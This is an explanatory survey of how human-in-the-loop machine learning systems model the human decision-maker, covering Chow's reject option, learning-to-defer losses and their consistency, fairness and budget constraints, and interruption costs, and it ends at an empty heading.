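# Modelling human decision-makers within human-in-the-loop machine learning systems

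## What a human-in-the-loop system assumes about the person

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine learning model and a person share the decision-making. The usual examples come from medical diagnosis, lending, bail hearings and the moderation of online forums. Either the model decides some cases and the person decides the rest, or the person decides every case with the model's advice. Whoever designs the division of work has to describe the person mathematically. The description can be as simple as a price per case or as detailed as an account of one individual's skills, habits and tiredness.

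Whether a system should pass a case to a person depends on what it assumes about that person's accuracy and the cost of their time. Suppose either a model or a radiologist will read a chest scan, and the model puts the probability that the scan is clear at 85%. If the radiologist never errs and her time is free, she should read this scan and every other one. If she never errs but a reading costs one-tenth as much as a wrong diagnosis, she should still read it, because the model's chance of error is 15%, which is more than one-tenth. If a reading costs one-fifth as much, she should leave the scan to the model. If her time is free but she is right about scans of this kind only 80% of the time, the model should also keep it. If her time is free and she is right 88% of the time at eight in the morning but 80% by noon, she should read the scan at eight and the model should read it at noon.

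### Basic terms

A classifier is a function that takes the facts about a case (here, the pixels of the scan) and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cancer" or "clear". It learns from past cases with known correct labels. A loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is. The simplest, the 0-1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Most classifiers also estimate a probability for each label. The highest of these is the classifier's confidence (0.85 in the example), which can be wrong.

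The decision-maker is the person in the system, whom many papers call the expert. Deferral means handing a case to the decision-maker instead of using the model's prediction, and the rejector is the function that chooses between them for each case. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the rejector returns 0 for the model and 1 for the person. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) uses "coverage" to mean the percentage of cases that the model decides without human help. At 90% coverage, a radiologist reads about one scan in ten. A designer can fix the coverage in advance and find the confidence threshold that produces it, or set the costs and accept the resulting coverage.

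### The oracle and the reject option

Much of the field assumes that the person is right. This assumption fits most naturally in active learning, a way to train a classifier when unlabelled cases are plentiful and labels are expensive. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes the procedure. Software ranks the unlabelled cases by how much each would probably improve the model, a person labels the top few, and the model is retrained on the enlarged set. The cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. The person in this loop is called an "oracle". The standard idealisation assumes a single oracle who never errs, never declines to answer, and charges either nothing or the same amount for every question.

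The word "oracle" is also used for people who work with a system after it has been trained. In what Andersen and Maalej call active moderation, a finished system sends its uncertain predictions to a "human oracle", although they warn that people and models both make mistakes. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) says that human-in-the-loop systems typically treat people as labelling oracles or as sources of domain knowledge. Katt and Kaski (2026) object in *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop* that oracles are poor models of people even in rather trivial systems, since people may not know the answer or may be biased. They argue for explicit models of the user.

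If the radiologist were an oracle, deferring to her could never add an error, and the only drawback would be the expense of consulting her. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, analysed the effect of such an expense in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques, and extended the analysis in 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow's machine could read a character correctly, misread it or reject it, and he assigned the highest loss to a misreading and the lowest to a correct reading. In the 1970 paper, he mentions that rejected characters go to "rescan or manual inspection".

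The rule comes from comparing the expected losses of predicting and deferring. Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a deferral c. If the model's confidence in its best label is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for predicting and c for deferring. Predicting is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently when p ≥ 1 − c. In terms of money, c is the cost of a deferral minus the cost of a correct answer, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of a correct answer. If a reading costs £40, an error £800 and a correct prediction nothing, c is 0.05, and the model predicts only on scans where its confidence is at least 95%.

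With two labels, the rule divides the range of probabilities into three. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where the classifier predicts "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 0.8, predicts "negative" when it is below 0.2, and defers in between. When c is above 0.5, a two-label classifier never defers, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5.

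Chow's 1970 paper also showed that, at the threshold, each further rejected case removes c errors on average. When c is 0.05, the radiologist must read about twenty more scans to prevent one more error, and the model would have classified about nineteen of them correctly.

All of this depends on the confidence being the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The formula also doesn't model the person who reads the scan. The charge c is the same for every scan, whatever answer comes back.

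### Five representations of the person

The constant-cost model uses Chow's c. It needs labelled cases to train the classifier and a single cost, which a hospital's finance department could supply without any record of radiologists' decisions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) makes the cost a function c(x) of the case x, so a long scan can cost more than a short one. If c(x) includes the chance that the radiologist misreads scan x, it partly describes her judgement as well as her time.

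*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) models the decision-maker as a fixed predictor whose errors vary by case. The designers cannot alter this predictor, and it may use side information, meaning facts about the case that the model does not see. The paper gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma. Under the reject option, the model would pass such cases to a doctor, which adds errors if the doctor is even worse at them. Learning to defer trains the classifier and the rejector together to account for these differences in accuracy between the person and the model. The constant-cost model is the special case in which the person's loss never varies.

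This representation needs far more data, because each training case must include the facts, the correct label and the person's own decision. The calculation can still include price as a separate term. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), for example, defines the cost of consulting an expert as the error in the expert's answer plus a fee. An accurate reader with a high fee and an inaccurate one with a low fee may have the same total cost, so a hospital would want to see the error and the fee separately.

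Madras and colleagues thought that the training data could sample decisions from many people, possibly crowd workers, because people's decisions show common trends. But pooling decisions can hide the differences between people that the rejector needs. Suppose that one radiologist is right about 98% of small nodules and 82% of old scars, that a colleague has the opposite strengths, and that the model is right about 92% of both. Pooled in equal numbers, the radiologists' decisions look like those of one person who is right 90% of the time on both, so the rejector sends every scan to the model. With an individual model, which represents each radiologist separately, the rejector would send the nodules to the first and the scars to the second, and accuracy would reach 98%. An individual model needs a checked history for each named radiologist, long enough to show weaknesses by type of case. A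 newly hired radiologist has no such history. For this problem, Mou and colleagues cite a method by Tailor and colleagues (2024) that adapts to people who were not in its training data.

Accuracy calculated from even a long history of one person's decisions averages over their good and bad hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A representation of the person can account for such changes by making accuracy depend on the time, on recent performance or, as in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), on accumulated workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also allows experts' availability to vary. Such representations need decisions in their original order and checks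 on whether those decisions were correct that arrive soon enough to be useful. In operation these checks are incomplete, because the system can observe the person's accuracy only on the cases it has deferred.

The richest models represent a person who reacts to the system. Simpler ones assume that the rejector's choice of cases doesn't affect how the person judges them. Pesenti and colleagues tested that assumption with 226 participants who classified images of galaxies. Those who received a heavily skewed selection were less accurate on the class that dominated it. The same paper gives the hypothetical example of an airport screener whose model defers only harmless pointed objects. The screener gets used to waving them through and might then miss a dangerous one. People who see a model's advice also react to it, by following it too readily or too seldom. Records from before the system was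 in use don't show these reactions, so the designers need decisions that people made while working with the system, preferably under several deliberately different versions of it.

A more detailed description of the person is also easier to get wrong. With 300 checked decisions, a designer can estimate a single accuracy of about 90% to within three or four percentage points. Dividing the same 300 evenly among ten readers, five kinds of scan and three parts of the day leaves only two decisions for each combination.

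### What "individual experience" includes

A person's experience can mean the training, skill and past cases they bring to the work. It can also mean what the work is like for them, such as how absorbing or draining they find it. The representations above are almost entirely about skill and history.

The 0-1 loss counts errors, Chow's cost counts errors and deferrals, and the cost in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* counts errors and fees. A person's boredom or satisfaction affects these objectives only by changing the number of errors or the amount charged. A rejector that minimises them could therefore fill a radiologist's day with the hospital's most ambiguous scans, and its objective would not penalise this.

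Researchers know that the work matters to the people doing it. Andersen and Maalej list tedium at scale among the drawbacks of active learning, and want people to step in for the difficult or interesting cases. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) cites findings that a person's emotional state affects both the teaching and the resulting model. Pesenti and colleagues describe a study by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), which found that people could feel more capable and more satisfied when they worked on deferred cases than on randomly chosen ones. The study measured satisfaction but did not make it part of what the rejector optimises. Doing so would require somebody to decide how many errors to accept in exchange for a tolerable working day.

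### Two measures of fairness

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of patients. Madras and colleagues used two measures to detect these differences, and applied both to the system's final decisions, whether the model or the person made them. Equalised odds requires the false negative rate (in screening, the share of ill patients the system misses) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags) to each be the same across groups. Minimum subgroup accuracy is the system's accuracy on the group for which it is least accurate.

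The two can disagree. The invented figures below compare two ways of dividing the same 2,000 scans between a model and a radiologist.

| Division of work | Patients | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 60 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 93.5% |
| A | 60 and over | 80 of 400 (20%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 89.0% |
| B | Under 60 | 38 of 100 (38%) | 27 of 900 (3%) | 93.5% |
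| B | 60 and over | 20 of 400 (5%) | 45 of 600 (7.5%) | 93.5% |

Division A satisfies equalised odds exactly, but its minimum subgroup accuracy is only 89%, because illness is more common among the older patients and the system is less accurate on ill patients than on healthy ones. Division B raises the minimum to 93.5% but misses more than a third of the ill younger patients. Madras and colleagues measured departures from equalised odds by averaging the gaps in false negative and false positive rates. This average is zero for A and 18.75 percentage points for B.

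If a doctor's decisions are biased against one group, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. A rejector can do this only if its designers have represented the doctor's bias, which they can't do by setting the same penalty for every deferral.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory shows what follows if the assumptions hold. Chow proved that the rule is optimal given true probabilities and fixed costs, but no proof can establish that a particular radiologist has a fixed cost. Simulation tests whether a method works when the person behaves as the designers specify. Madras and colleagues used semi-synthetic data, with real cases and a second classifier in place of the decision-maker, because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. Success in such a simulation is evidence about the method, but very weak evidence about judges or doctors.

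Experiments with people can isolate a cause, because the researchers control who sees what. The galaxy task of Pesenti and colleagues required no special expertise, which made it practical to run with 226 people, but it is unclear how far the result applies to radiologists. Records from working systems describe professionals making decisions with consequences. But the cases that reach a person are seldom a random sample, and the correct answer may be missing for many of them, for example when nobody follows up a patient the system cleared. Field trials address the selection problem by randomly assigning cases or staff to different arrangements. They are the most direct test of whether a system improves decisions, though a trial that compares only whole arrangements may not show which assumption about the person made the difference.

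## Theory: deciding whether the model or the person should answer

Chow's rule compares the model's chance of error with a fixed threshold. Learning to defer replaces that threshold with the person's chance of error. This small change makes training much harder. Most of the theory since 2018 concerns how to train a classifier and a rejector under the new rule, and what successful training guarantees.

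### The system loss

Madras and colleagues start from the probability that the whole system gives to the correct label. If the rejector keeps a case for the model (s = 0), this is the model's probability for that label. If the rejector defers the case (s = 1), it is the person's. The negative logarithm of this probability is a loss, which is 0 when the system is certain of the right answer and grows as that certainty falls. Adding up the cases gives

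system loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

Only one of the two terms applies to each case. If the 0-1 loss replaces the logarithm, the formula counts the system's errors.

The person may have information the model lacks, but the rejector can use only the model's inputs to predict how well the person will do.

The objective for the reject option has the same first term but charges a constant c for each deferral:

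reject-option loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × c]

Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer. The proof adds an optional penalty γ per deferral to the system loss and assumes that the person's loss is α on every case. The deferral term then becomes s × (α + γ), which is the reject option with c = α + γ. If the person is an oracle, α = 0 and so c = γ.

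The theorem can also apply to a person who makes mistakes. The rejector treats cases with identical model inputs alike, so only the person's average loss on those cases matters. A doctor who errs at random on 10% of every kind of case has an average loss of 0.1 everywhere, so a constant cost describes her accurately. It becomes inaccurate when her error rate varies with the model's inputs.

Madras and colleagues trained their systems in two ways. The first learns two thresholds on an existing classifier's score and defers the cases in between. The rejector uses only the score, so it treats two cases with equal scores alike even if the doctor is far better at one of them. The second gives a neural network another output, the probability of deferring, which can depend on all the facts of the case. During training, the program draws s, the choice of whether to defer, at random with that probability.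 It uses a smooth approximation to the draw because training needs a gradient, which a yes-or-no choice doesn't provide. The researchers tested both methods on simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent.

### The best possible rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises the system's errors. Take all the cases with the same facts x. Let p(x) be the true probability of the most likely label, and a(x) the probability that the person is right. Predicting the most likely label is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), and any other label is wrong at least as often. Deferring is wrong with probability 1 − a(x). The system should therefore defer when

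a(x) ≥ p(x)

No other rule has a lower error rate, because this one chooses whichever of the classifier and the person is less likely to be wrong on each input x. If each deferral also carries a penalty of c, the system defers only when the person's accuracy exceeds the classifier's by at least c (*When More Experts Hurt*, 2026). When several people are available, the system compares the classifier's accuracy, p(x), with that of the most accurate person.

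Suppose a clinic has 100 cases of each of three types. The model is right on 60% of the first type, 75% of the second and 95% of the third, and its confidence matches its accuracy. The doctor is right on 55%, 90% and 97%, respectively.

| Rule | Types deferred | Deferrals | Correct out of 300 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | 0 | 230 | 76.7% |
| Doctor alone | All | 300 | 242 | 80.7% |
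| Constant cost of 0.3 | First | 100 | 225 | 75.0% |
| Compare accuracies, charge of 0.05 | Second | 100 | 245 | 81.7% |
| Compare accuracies, no charge | Second and third | 200 | 247 | 82.3% |

The constant-cost rule defers when the model's chance of error is above 0.3, so it sends the doctor the first type of case, on which she is 5 points less accurate than the model. The combined system is then less accurate than either of them working alone. She is 15 points more accurate than the model on the second type and 2 points more accurate on the third. A rule that compares their accuracies and subtracts a penalty of 0.05 for each deferral sends her only the second type. It also defers 100 cases, but yields 20 more correct answers than the constant-cost rule.

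Changing the constant wouldn't fix the first rule, because it always defers cases in order of the model's uncertainty and so can't defer the second type without also deferring the first. A constant of 0.2 defers both types and gives 80.0%, and a constant below 0.05 defers every case to the doctor. But if the doctor were right on 90% of the first type, her advantage would be largest where the model is least sure, and the first 100 deferrals under both rules would be of the first type. How much a hospital gains from modelling its doctor depends on whether she and the model do badly on the same kinds of cases.

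### A loss that training can minimise

Nobody knows p(x) and a(x), so a program has to learn the rule from past cases. Minimising the error count directly doesn't work for a neural network, because a small change to the network's weights usually changes no answers. The count therefore can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weights. Training instead minimises a surrogate loss, which changes smoothly as the weights change.

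Mozannar and Sontag give the network one output for each label and one more for deferral. The softmax function, which exponentiates the raw scores and divides each by their total, turns them into positive numbers q that sum to 1. For a case whose correct label is y, their loss is

loss = −log q(y) − [person was right] × log q(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the network for putting weight on the correct label. The second rewards it for putting weight on deferral, but only where the person was right. When the person erred, what remains is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. When the person was right, the two terms compete, since the outputs have to share a total of 1. In use, the system takes whichever output is largest, and defers if that is the deferral output.

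This surrogate loss has the property of consistency: minimising it over all possible functions gives the best possible classifier and rejector. The proof begins by noting that, if any function is allowed, the outputs can be chosen separately for each x. The average loss at x is

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y) − a(x) log q(defer)

where p(y|x) is the true probability of label y. The weights on the logarithms are the label probabilities, which sum to 1, and a(x), so their total is 1 + a(x). Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the loss is smallest when the outputs are proportional to the weights:

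q(y) = p(y|x) / (1 + a(x)) and q(defer) = a(x) / (1 + a(x))

Dividing everything by the same number doesn't change the order, so the deferral output is the largest exactly when a(x) is larger than every label's probability, which is the optimal rule. If the clinic's cases have two possible labels, the ideal outputs for the first type are 0.39 and 0.26 for the labels and 0.35 for deferral, so the model answers. For the second type they are 0.39, 0.13 and 0.47, so the system defers.

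Mozannar and Sontag also showed that a version of the Madras loss for many labels is not consistent. It scores the classifier by log loss and the person by 0-1 loss, which are on different scales. On the clinic's first type, the lowest average log loss that any classifier can achieve is 0.67 (−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4), while the doctor's average error is 0.45. A system that minimised this mixture would defer these cases to her, although the model makes fewer errors on them. The mismatch had the opposite effect in one of their experiments with images, where the network's log loss on its training images went to zero, the simulated expert's loss stayed constant, and the system learned never to defer. They also objected that the Madras loss needs an estimate of how uncertain each human decision is, whereas their own loss needs only the decision.

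### Why the two parts need joint training

Mozannar and Sontag credit a simpler approach to Raghu and colleagues (2019). It trains a classifier as usual, trains a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and defers to the person when the second model is more confident than the classifier. This approach is also consistent, but it fails when the classifier is too simple to do well on every case, because the classifier uses its limited capacity on cases that the person will decide anyway.

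Their example has two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the ill from the healthy about as well as any boundary can. In the larger group, some patients can only be separated by a complicated curve, and others look identical to the model whether they are ill or healthy. The expert classifies the whole larger group perfectly, partly by using information the model doesn't have. A classifier trained on all the patients is fitted to minimise total errors, so its line is likely to suit neither group. If the classifier and rejector are trained together, the rejector can learn to send the larger group to the expert, and the classifier can fit its line to the smaller one.

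When Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 random versions of this situation, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only after they changed the loss. They added a weight to the first term for the cases that the expert gets right, and the gain appeared when they set it to 0, so that the classifier ignored those cases. With the weight at 1, joint training only matched separate training. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that the loss is provably consistent only when the weight is 1, so the version that did better in this simulation lacks that guarantee.

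Joint training with the consistent loss helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, it reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for two separately trained networks.

### Estimating how often the person is right

The optimal rule depends only on which of p(x) and a(x) is larger, but other uses require their actual values. A hospital that wants to change the charge for a deferral after training needs to know how much more accurate the doctor is than the model. A doctor who receives a case might want to know how risky it is. For these uses, the estimates should be calibrated. For example, the person should be right on about 70% of the cases where their estimated accuracy is 70%.

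Rearranging the formula for the ideal outputs gives a(x) = q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)). For the clinic's second type, 0.474 / 0.526 gives the doctor's accuracy of 90%. But the softmax allows the deferral output to exceed one half, which makes the estimated accuracy exceed 100%. Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert who was right on 75% of the pictures in five classes and 20% in five others. The trained system's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. Even with the estimates capped at 100%, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 7.6 percentage points.

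Their fix replaces the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no predictions, one for each label and one for whether the expert is right. The loss is still consistent, and the gap fell to 3.0 points, but the label probabilities no longer have to sum to 1.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, proved that the problem affects every loss of this general form that treats deferral as interchangeable with the labels, so the softmax is not the cause. Label probabilities have to sum to 1, while the person's accuracy is a separate number between 0 and 1, so the two need different treatment. Their version applies the softmax to the labels alone and computes the person's accuracy with a formula whose result can't exceed 1. The formula also preserves the order of the scores, which keeps the loss consistent.

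The repair greatly reduced the number of deferrals. In one test with 100 image classes, the simulated expert was right 94% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. The original loss gave an error rate of 18.7% while deferring about 60% of the images. The loss of Cao and colleagues gave 19.3% while deferring about 15%, so it would need about a quarter of a human expert's time for almost the same accuracy.

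### Charges and extra experts can weaken the classifier

A consistent loss can still train a poor classifier. According to *When More Experts Hurt*, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) found that adding a penalty for deferral causes this. The more general loss from which Mozannar and Sontag derived theirs shows why. It treats deferral as one more action and weights the logarithm of each action's predicted probability by how far that action's penalty falls below the largest penalty.

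Suppose there are 100 labels, deferring adds a penalty of 0.05, and the person gets a case wrong. The total penalty is then 1.05 for deferring (1 for the error plus 0.05), 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the correct label. The correct label therefore gets a weight of 1.05, and the 99 wrong labels get 0.05 each, or 4.95 in total. The correct label still has the largest single weight, so the loss remains consistent, but most of the training signal on this case goes to wrong answers. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed a correction applied after training, and Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a loss that removes the unwanted term during training.

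Adding people causes a similar problem. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) showed that the extended version of the Mozannar and Sontag loss multiplies its updates by one plus the number of experts who were right. If twenty readers all read an easy scan correctly, the scan counts 21 times, although nineteen of them add nothing to the decision. On a standard image test, a system trained with this loss was 81.5% accurate with 8 near-duplicate simulated experts and 71.2% accurate with 32. The classifier alone was about 91% accurate.

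One attempted fix, called PiCCE, rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. This pushes down the scores of all the others, including a specialist who is the best choice for a few cases. Montreuil and colleagues instead train the classifier with its own softmax and separately predict whether each expert will be right. Their system stayed at about 92% however many duplicate experts they added. They also proved a bound on the system's excess error that doesn't grow with the number of experts, provided each expert's weight in the loss stays fixed.

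The differences were much smaller with human answers. With 20 human responses used for each image, six losses gave average accuracies between 94.6% and 96.2%. Each "expert" in that test was made up of different people's answers to different images, so the test couldn't show whether any of these losses learns one person's strengths.

### Hardness, and an exact algorithm

Training an ordinary linear classifier is easy when a straight boundary separates the labels perfectly, because linear programming can find it quickly. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that this is no longer true when the model can defer to a person. Even if some linear classifier and linear rejector together make no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss. This result assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP are different,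 as most researchers believe.

The proof assumes the person always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only where the classifier outputs "yes" and the rejector does not pass the case to the person, so its "yes" region is the overlap of two half-spaces (a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary). Finding two half-spaces whose overlap fits a set of labels was already known to be hard, and an efficient method for deferral would solve that problem too.

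For moderately sized problems, Mozannar and colleagues gave an exact algorithm. Each training case gets two yes-or-no variables: r is 1 if the system defers, and t is 1 if the classifier would be wrong. The classifier's contribution to the error count is (1 − r) × t, and multiplied variables are awkward for optimisation software. Because both are 0 or 1, the product equals the larger of 0 and t − r, which linear inequalities can express. The task becomes

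minimise Σ [max(0, t − r) + r × (1 if the person was wrong, 0 if right)]

with further inequalities tying r and t to the two boundaries. Commercial solvers can handle this form, known as a mixed-integer linear program, but the time it takes grows steeply with the number of cases.

For larger problems they proposed another surrogate loss:

loss = −2 log (q(y) + [person was right] × q(defer))

The new loss puts the sum inside the logarithm, so when the person was right, the network can bring the loss to zero by putting its weight on either the correct label or deferral. The 2020 loss penalises the network for missing the correct label even on cases it will defer. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and some noise, the lowest achievable error was 7.5%. The exact algorithm reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the 2020 loss, the best of the earlier methods, 21.4%.

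The new loss has a different guarantee, called realisable consistency. Ordinary consistency assumes that training can choose from all possible functions, whereas realisable consistency applies to a restricted family, such as linear functions. If some classifier and rejector in the family make no errors, minimising the loss within the family finds such a pair. The multi-label version of the Madras loss also has this property, but the 2020 loss does not. Mozannar and colleagues couldn't establish whether their new loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is, and constructed related losses that keep both guarantees when deferral has more general costs.

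They also tested six losses on data with real human answers, and the theoretical distinctions made little difference to system accuracy. It ranged from 91.6% to 92.2% on hate speech, from 66.0% to 66.8% on predicting reoffending, and from 96.3% to 96.8% on images. With three runs per loss, many of the differences in accuracy are within the variation between runs.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the guarantees to more complicated systems. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) deals with several experts and emphasises bounds that apply before training reaches a perfect minimum. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers systems in which the classifier is already trained and only the rejector has to be learned. Its losses have both kinds of consistency, but the realisable kind holds only under the constant-cost model, where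 the cost of each expert is a fixed fee that does not depend on their errors.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, let the system choose both the expert and what extra information to give that expert. They show how easily a reasonable-looking loss can fail. Suppose the first expert's expected cost is 0.10 without the extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second expert's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. One natural construction multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information. In its exponential form, it scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of their two costs, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It therefore picks the second expert, because the first expert's score includes the high cost of an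 option that nobody would use.

### Budgets and equal error rates

A hospital may have a fixed number of radiologist hours instead of a price for each one. Mozannar and colleagues write this as a limit on the share of cases deferred:

share of cases with r = 1 ≤ β

The best rule under a budget is to rank cases by the person's advantage, a(x) − p(x), and defer from the top until the budget runs out or the advantage reaches zero. The advantage of the last case deferred then acts as a penalty on each deferral. In the clinic, a budget of 100 deferrals selects the second type, as would any penalty between 0.02 and 0.15. The rule treats deferrals as independent, so it ignores queues and the effects of interrupting the person.

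The same paper's fairness constraint requires the final decisions, whether made by the model or the person, to have equal error rates across groups. Both constraints are linear in the variables of the exact algorithm, so the solver can enforce them on the training data. Equal error rates are a weaker requirement than equalised odds, because one group can still have more missed illnesses and another more false alarms.

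The effect of the constraint depends on the budget. In an invented example, 300 patients are under 60 and 300 are 60 or over, with the error rates below, and radiologists have enough time for 300 scans. The model cannot distinguish between patients within each group.

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 12% | 14% | |
| Radiologist's error rate | 2% | 6% | |
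| Errors with the most accurate use of 300 deferrals | 6 | 42 | 48 |
| Errors with equal error rates | 26 | 26 | 52 |

The radiologist's advantage is larger for younger patients, so the most accurate policy gives them all of her time. For the two groups to have equal error rates, she must read 100 scans from younger patients and 200 from older ones. This results in four more errors overall, but 16 fewer in the older group.

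If there were no limit on deferrals, the radiologist would read every case, and the error rates would be 2% for younger patients and 6% for older patients. The system could then equalise them only by making more errors on younger patients, for example by leaving 40% of them to the less accurate model. More generally, when the model has each patient's group as an input and deferral has no limit or penalty, the optimal rule already gives each group its lowest achievable error rate, so the rates can be equalised only by making one group worse off.

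Madras and colleagues used a penalty instead of a strict constraint. They measured departure from equalised odds using predicted probabilities, so that the measure changes smoothly, and added a multiple of it to the loss. Somebody has to choose the multiple, and a larger one puts more weight on fairness and less on accuracy. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, derived the best rule under several constraints at once, including fairness and a limit on how often the expert intervenes. They did this by generalising the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best statistical test with a fixed rate of false alarms. Their algorithm came closer to satisfying its constraints than the alternatives did on two data sets, one about reoffending and one about income.

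### Finite data, restricted models and people who change

Consistency describes what happens at the exact minimum of the surrogate loss, but real training stops short of it. Cao and colleagues proved that the system's excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss. If training ends 0.01 above the minimum, the bound allows up to 14 percentage points of avoidable error. To guarantee less than one point, training would have to end within 0.00005 of the minimum. Systems usually do better than this worst case, but the guarantee alone is not enough to reassure a hospital with a few thousand checked decisions.

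Those decisions are also expensive to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) observes that analyses of consistency generally assume the necessary labels and costs are available, with no limit on collecting them. Two consistent methods can also differ in how much they learn from the same records. In the setting where the system buys information for the expert, Montreuil and colleagues analysed training records that each reveal only one of several sources, chosen at random. With ten sources, the standard consistent loss makes the part of the estimate's variance that comes from the expert's errors ten times as large as it would be with complete records. Their alternative reduces the variance by using whether one particular expert was right without extra information, which every record contains.

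The usual guarantees may not apply to a restricted family of models. Ordinary consistency gives no guarantee for linear functions unless the best rule is linear. Realisable consistency covers them only if a perfect pair exists, which is implausible in medicine, where the same symptoms can have different causes. Mao, Mohri and Zhong give bounds for restricted families without that assumption. These bounds include a correction for what the family can't represent, which is certain to disappear only when every function is allowed.

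All of these results also assume that a(x) is fixed. Suppose the clinic trains its system on last year's records, and the doctor's accuracy on the second type then drops from 90% to 70%. The rejector keeps sending her those cases. The system's accuracy falls to 75.0%, which is worse than the model alone, while the surrogate loss on the training records stays at its minimum. The drop would show up in new records, and retraining on them could correct the rejector.

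Retraining may not be enough if the deferrals change the doctor, as they changed the participants who classified galaxies for Pesenti and colleagues. Her accuracy on one case then depends on which other cases the rejector sends her. The proof of the optimal rule relies on choosing the better option separately for each x, which is not valid when deferring one scan changes her chance of reading the next one correctly.

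## Theory: how limited human attention is priced

Deferring a scan takes up the radiologist's time and can also delay other patients. Suppose she needs six minutes per scan. If she is idle when the model defers one, she reads it at once. If twenty scans are already waiting, the new one waits two hours, and every scan that joins the queue behind it waits six minutes longer, until the queue next empties. The constant-cost model uses the same c in both cases. A value of c that is right on average therefore sends her too many scans when she is busy and too few when she is not. Capping the share of scans deferred doesn't fix this, because a cap limits how many are deferred but not when.

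### When to interrupt one person

The cost of a question also depends on what else the person is doing. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, built this into the decision rule of LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, a classifier estimated the probability p that the user wanted an appointment. The program could create the appointment, ask the user first or do nothing. Each option has one utility if the user wants the appointment and another if not, and its expected utility is

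p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if unwanted)

The program chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The utilities below are invented.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The expected utility is p for acting, 0.8 for asking and 1 − 0.8p for doing nothing. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 25%, ask when p is between 25% and 80%, and act when p is above 80%. If the user is absorbed in other work, a question is more annoying, and the utility of asking might fall to 0.6. The program should then ask only when p is between 50% and 60%. If the utility of asking falls to 0.5, the program should never ask.

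Horvitz noted that the other utilities change too. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating, and doing nothing does more harm when the user is in a hurry. LookOut could also wait longer before offering help with long messages, because users spent more time on them before opening the calendar.

This account quantifies the burden of an interruption for one user and one message at a time. It has no term for the other questions the user could be answering instead.

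### Reviewers as a queue

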